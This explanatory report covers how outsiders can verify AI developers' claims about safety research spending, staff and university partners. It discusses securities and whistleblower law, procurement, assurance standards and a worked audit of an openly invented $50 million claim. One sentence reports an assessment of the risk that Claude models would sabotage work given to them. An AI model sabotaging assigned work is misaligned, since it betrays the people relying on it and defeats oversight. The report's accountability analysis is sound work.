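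On the cover page of its filing, Anthropic gives the founders' voting power as 50.1 per cent on most matters, but describes its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" in words that a court would probably treat as puffery. Investors need the voting figure to know who controls the company, and securities lawyers would insist on it. The filing appears to give no figure for spending on safety research, and new American accounting rules won't require one. Starting with their 2027 annual reports, listed companies will have to break down their main expenses by type of cost, such as employee pay, but not by purpose.

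As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic also has duties that most companies don't. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. At least every two years, it must give shareholders a statement with its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and factual information about the results. Anthropic could choose the share of computing power its safety researchers get as one of these standards.

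But the company chooses the standards itself. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think this gives it wide leeway, and Chakravorti writes that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The ABC article also mentions Anthropic's pledge of at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Readers can check that pledge against future filings, but it isn't specifically for safety research.

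Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that is about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold, but it would probably lose the case, because Delaware courts accept any informed and disinterested decision by directors unless no sensible person would have approved it.

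The listing also exposes Anthropic to lawsuits over what it says outside the prospectus. Investors in a listed company can sue over false statements on its website, in an interview or in a voluntary report if the statements affected the share price. Unlike in a case over the prospectus, they have to prove that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Microsoft, Google and Meta already faced this risk. A future Hiroshima report from Anthropic will therefore carry more legal risk than its 2025 report, which may lead the company to make it more accurate or shorter.

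SEC staff usually send a company questions about its draft prospectus and publish the correspondence at least 20 business days after they finish their review. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Readers can look for any letter in which the staff asked the company to support a statement about safety.

### Protection for people who report false claims

Regulators who can demand records still need to know which ones to ask for, and often only employees can tell them. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that these employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, among others. Large developers must also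 offer an anonymous reporting channel inside the company.

The second ground is the important one for research claims. An employee who complains that a safety team got too few chips isn't describing a specific danger. But if the team works on catastrophic risk and the company has publicly claimed that the team got plenty, the employee may be reporting an illegal false statement.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. An accountant who knows that the research budget is half the published figure would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. In the EU, people who report violations of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

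The SEC also pays employees whose tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money. A company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop staff from contacting the SEC. In 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements did this. The rewards cover only claims that matter to investors, however, so an employee who revealed that a company had exaggerated a grant to a university would probably receive nothing.

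### What governments can do without new laws

The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It could send the leading American developers a similar order about safety research, with one definition of that research for all of them, and publish the totals. The order wouldn't need approval from the White House budget office because it would go to fewer than ten companies.

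Government institutes that test models could ask companies for more in their voluntary agreements, such as permission to publish how long the institutes had access to each model. A company could refuse, but its refusal would be informative if other companies had agreed.

Governments are also large customers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies when they buy large language models. The aim was to check that the models were politically neutral, but an agency could use the same approach for safety by asking for the dates and results of tests on the model, the names of the outside testers, and a contractual right to inspect the records.

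A false answer in a bid is riskier for a company than one in a voluntary report. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The government has to show that the false statement really mattered to its decision to pay, so an agency should state in the contract why it needs the information and act on the answers.

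Procurement works best for research connected to the product. Under EU rules, public buyers must choose criteria linked to the subject of the contract and can't score a bidder's general corporate policies. A ministry can therefore ask how the developer studied the risks of the chatbot it wants to buy, but it can't give the developer extra marks for a $5 million grant to a university.

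## How an auditor would test a research claim

A company that wants people to believe a claim can voluntarily hire an independent professional to compare it with the underlying records and publish a conclusion. Accountants call this assurance. Companies in many industries already buy it for figures outside their financial accounts, such as carbon emissions. No large AI developer appears to have bought it for a claim about safety research, although most of the work would be routine for an accounting firm.

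### Limited and reasonable assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for this work, which individual countries can adopt. Its general standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), defines two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion that the figure is correct in all material respects. "Material" means important enough to affect readers' decisions. An audit of a company's accounts gives this level of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong.

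Under the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), an auditor who notices a problem has to keep investigating until it's clear whether a material error is likely, even though the negative wording of the conclusion sounds evasive. The guide describes limited assurance as a range, from just above the least that would be useful to readers to just below reasonable assurance. Two companies with identically worded conclusions may therefore have paid for very different amounts of work.

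ISSA 5000 is a newer standard for sustainability reports. According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance* (2025), it applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 and replaces ISAE 3000 for such reports. A claim about safety research could fall under either standard, because a company could argue that preventing harm to people is a social matter and so part of sustainability. The choice matters little here because both standards have the same two levels of assurance.

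The auditor doesn't have to be an accountant. According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), anyone can use the new standard if they follow rules on ethics, independence and quality control at least as strict as the accounting profession's. A specialist AI testing organisation could qualify if it adopted such rules.

Both standards also require suitable criteria, meaning clear rules for what the company should count and how. The IAASB says criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. This is the weakest point for claims about safety research, because the Hiroshima questionnaire doesn't define safety research and a company would have to write its own definition. A company could write criteria that count content moderation as research and value free credits at list price. An auditor who accepted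 those criteria could then confirm that a flattering total was accurate. The guide warns of this and tells auditors to be especially sceptical of criteria that companies write themselves. The Frascati criteria for research, plus a published definition of safety, would be a much better basis.

### The properties an auditor tests

For reasonable assurance, the auditor considers separately each way in which a figure could be wrong. Five properties matter most for a research claim.

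| Property | Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did the spending or the project happen? | Payroll, bank transfers, letters from partners |
| Completeness | Did the company leave out anything that changes the picture? | The full research ledger, cancelled grants, all compute logs |
| Valuation | Is the amount right? | Logs of credits used, the cost of serving them |
| Classification | Is it safety research? | Job descriptions, project plans, grant agreements |
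| Timing | Did it happen in the period claimed? | Payment dates, grant schedules |

Auditors rarely rely on one record. To confirm that a company paid a grant, an auditor needs evidence of the bank transfer, because the grant agreement proves only that the company promised the money. A letter that a university sends directly to the auditor is better evidence than a copy from the company's files. Compute logs show which team ran a job, but the company chose the project labels, so the auditor would pick some jobs at random and ask the researchers what each job was for.

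Classification is the hardest property to test because testing it requires someone who understands the research. ISAE 3000 lets auditors use outside experts, so an accounting firm could check the payroll itself and hire a machine-learning researcher to read the project plans.

An auditor also needs to know the industry to judge whether a report is complete. In one of the IAASB's examples, a mining company reports its progress on the UN's development goals but leaves out the goal on marine life. An auditor who didn't know that mining can contaminate water might not ask why. Similarly, an AI company might describe its research on criminal misuse at length but include nothing on whether people become dependent on its chatbot.

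In another of the guide's examples of scepticism, a food company says its emissions fell because a lockdown cut production. But the company makes tinned and dried food, which people buy more of in a lockdown, so the auditors check the sales records before going back to management. They find that sales rose. An auditor could similarly check the hiring records of an AI company that claimed to have doubled its safety team.

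### An invented claim of $50 million

Suppose a company says it invests $50 million a year in safety research and works with 40 universities. In its ledger, the $50 million is made up of four items: $28 million in salaries, $10 million in model credits, a $9 million grant programme and $3 million in event sponsorship. The table breaks these down further, using the auditor's findings.

| Part of the claim | Claimed | Supported | Finding |
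|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries of safety researchers | $12 million | $12 million | True |
| Salaries of product moderators | $16 million | $0 | True but misclassified |
| Credits that universities used | $5 million | $1 million | Arguable |
| Credits that nobody used | $5 million | $0 | False |
| Grants paid this year | $3 million | $3 million | True |
| Grants promised for later years | $6 million | $0 | False |
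| Event sponsorship | $3 million | $0 | True but misclassified |
| Total | $50 million | $16 million | |

The payroll confirms all $28 million in salaries, but the job descriptions show that $16 million of it went to people who check flagged posts against written rules. This routine moderation does not meet the Frascati criteria for research. The sponsorship doesn't count as research spending either, because it paid for conferences where other people presented research that the company had not funded.

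The company falsely counted two amounts as part of this year's investment. It hasn't paid the first, which is $6 million of its multi-year pledge. The second is $5 million in credits that the universities never used, so they cost the company nothing.

The value of the credits that universities did use is arguable. They would have cost the universities $5 million at list price, but serving the requests cost the company only $1 million. The lower figure fits the word "invests" better, because an investment is what the company gives up. The higher figure would have been fine if the company had written that it "provided credits with a list price of $5 million".

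The supported total is $16 million, or 32 per cent of the claim. If the company's whole research budget is $4 billion, the share for safety falls from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Even if the auditor counted the used credits at list price and assumed that the moderators spent a tenth of their time inventing new detection methods, the total would be $21.6 million, still less than half of the claim.

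The auditor should also look for errors that make the company look worse than it is. This claim leaves out the computing power that the safety researchers used. If the logs showed that they used $10 million worth, the company could fairly report $26 million. The auditor should check the research budget for omissions too, because leaving out $1 billion of the $4 billion would make the safety share look a third larger.

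All 40 universities have some link with the company, so the number isn't false. But 25 of them only received credits, which makes them users of a product, misclassified as collaborators. Another 10 received sponsorship, and counting them as collaborators is arguable because a sponsor may or may not have any contact with the researchers. Only five had joint projects with the company, and only three of those were free to publish their results without its approval.

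An auditor wouldn't need to write to every university to discover this. If the auditor picked five of the 40 at random, there would be a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one had received only credits. Sampling is much worse at finding a rare problem. If the company had invented a single partnership, an auditor who wrote to five universities would have only a 12.5 per cent chance of catching it, and one who wrote to 20 would have a 50 per cent chance. This is one reason even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty.

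With $34 million of the $50 million unsupported, the auditor couldn't give a clean conclusion at either level. The company would probably correct the claim before publishing it. An accurate version might read: "This year we spent $12 million on safety researchers' salaries and $3 million on grants, and gave universities credits that cost us $1 million. We ran joint projects with five universities, and three of them can publish without our approval." The auditor couldn't tell from the records whether the research was any good, or whether the company would have done it anyway.

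### Audits of frontier AI companies

The most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers comes from a group led by Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its central idea is that AI companies shouldn't evaluate their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside audits of the most advanced AI effective and universal.

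*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to non-public information. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) but doesn't apply them to claims about research, so the third column below is an inference from the access that each level gives.

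| Level | Length and access | What it could show about a research claim | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; one system, an organisation chart, written statements from the company | Whether the safety teams exist on paper | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; compute allocation records, decision records, interviews across departments | Whether records and staff support the company's account | $1 million or more |
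| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, detailed compute accounts, any member of staff | What share of computing power the safety teams received | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent audit teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Whether the company falsified its records | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest.

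Claims about research start to become testable at AAL-2. If OpenAI had commissioned such an audit in early 2024, the auditor could have read the compute allocation records and interviewed the Superalignment team about the promised 20 per cent. The audit would probably have revealed the dispute, though it might not have settled the exact percentage. Brundage and colleagues caution that tracking computing power is technically difficult, and auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take some claims about it on trust.

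Their proposal concentrates on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It doesn't cover research spending, grants or university partnerships. That focus is sensible, because a dangerous model matters more than an exaggerated grant, but research claims are much easier to audit. Most of the evidence is in payroll and payment records, so a company could commission an audit now without waiting for new technical methods.

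The audits companies have commissioned so far are mostly about models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report as one of the first audits at AAL-1. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the work people gave them, and METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results and safeguards. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and showed them unpublished drafts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models.

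None of this work appears to have covered a claim about research spending, staff or partners. Brundage and colleagues also knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. They found that outsiders mostly measure what models do and rarely verify specific statements, partly because companies haven't made statements specific enough to verify.

The industry's own guidance has the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessors to help confirm safety claims, but excludes broader auditing and compliance checks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its safety framework, but also finds that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

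### Objections to auditing

In most industries the company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Regulators in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. If an AI auditor's clients all paid equal fees, it would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent, or eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. There may be too few leading AI developers for several specialist firms to have that many clients each.

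Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a company it audits. AEF-1, a standard drawn up by a group of testing organisations, already requires auditors to disclose financial ties and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules don't stop auditors from hoping to be hired again. Insurers, a regulator or an industry-wide levy could fund the audits instead, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and don't recommend one.

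The proposal has its own conflicts of interest. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out the audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they don't make the arguments wrong. They are easier to avoid when auditing research claims, because a general accounting firm with thousands of clients could do most of the work and wouldn't depend on any AI developer.

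The cost of an audit is a serious objection for small firms. An audit at $1 million would be 0.025 per cent of a $4 billion research budget. But a start-up that spends $2 million a year on research would have to spend at least 15 per cent of that on even the cheapest level of audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product if they had to be audited.

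A small firm could buy assurance on only part of its report. Under ISSA 5000, the information an auditor checks can be as short as one paragraph or table, and different parts of a report can have different levels of assurance. A firm might get reasonable assurance on its grant payments and none on the rest. An even cheaper option is an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which an accountant carries out a fixed list of checks, such as matching three grants to bank transfers, and reports the results. This isn't assurance under ISAE 3000 because the accountant draws no overall conclusion, but it would still be better evidence than the firm's word alone.

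Companies also worry that an auditor might see salaries, unpublished findings or research on biological weapons. Companies negotiating a merger handle a similar problem with "clean rooms", where a few people can study confidential files under strict controls. An AI company could let auditors read its records on its premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the totals and the conclusion.

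Outsiders can also check redactions. METR read an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's safety documents and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. An auditor could do the same for a list of secret research projects. The criteria should state in advance what the company may withhold. Otherwise, under the IAASB's guidance, the auditor would normally treat the omission of confidential information as a misstatement.

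### Making an answer checkable

In version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire, a company can tick "independent auditors" as a group it works with on reducing risk. But the OECD doesn't ask whether anyone has checked the company's answers about research. Bogen and colleagues had recommended showing readers which parts of a report an auditor had examined. Seven extra fields would make the answers about research much easier to check. The right-hand column shows what the invented company would enter if it employed 40 safety researchers and hadn't hired an auditor.

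| Field | Invented company's entry |
|---|---|
| Money spent this year, by type | $12 million on researchers' salaries, $3 million on grants |
| Money promised but not yet paid | $6 million |
| Credits: list value, amount used, cost to the company | $10 million, $5 million, $1 million |
| Definition of safety research, and full-time-equivalent staff who do it | Original research on finding, measuring or reducing harm, without moderation; 40 staff |
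| Total research spending for the same year | $4 billion |
| Each partner's name, the dates, the type of support and any right to publish freely | 5 joint projects (3 free to publish), 10 sponsorships, 25 credits only, with names and dates attached |
| Outside check: who did it, under which standard, at what level | None |

Filling this in would take much longer than answering the current research questions, at least in the first year. Small firms could leave out the total research budget. "None" should be an acceptable answer in the last field, because the field is there so readers can see how much checking they still have to do.

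A reader with only public sources can do a smaller version of the audit:

1. Save a dated copy of the company's answer and of every page it links to.
2. Set aside everything that is promised, planned or in credits, and see how much cash is left.
3. Look for each partner's own announcement, and for the payment in charity tax returns or government lists of grants.
4. Search for papers with authors from both the company and the partner. If a joint project is more than two years old and has produced none, ask why.
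5. Divide the remaining sum by the research spending in the company's annual report, if it publishes one.
6. Ask two or three partners what they received and whether the company can stop them from publishing.
7. Record anything you couldn't check as unknown, and don't count it as false.

For the invented company, this would work well for checking the claim about universities, if the company named them. A few emails would probably show that most had only received credits, and a search for joint papers would turn up some of the five real projects. It would work badly for checking the spending, because the payroll isn't public and a reader couldn't discover that the largest item, $16 million, had paid for moderation.
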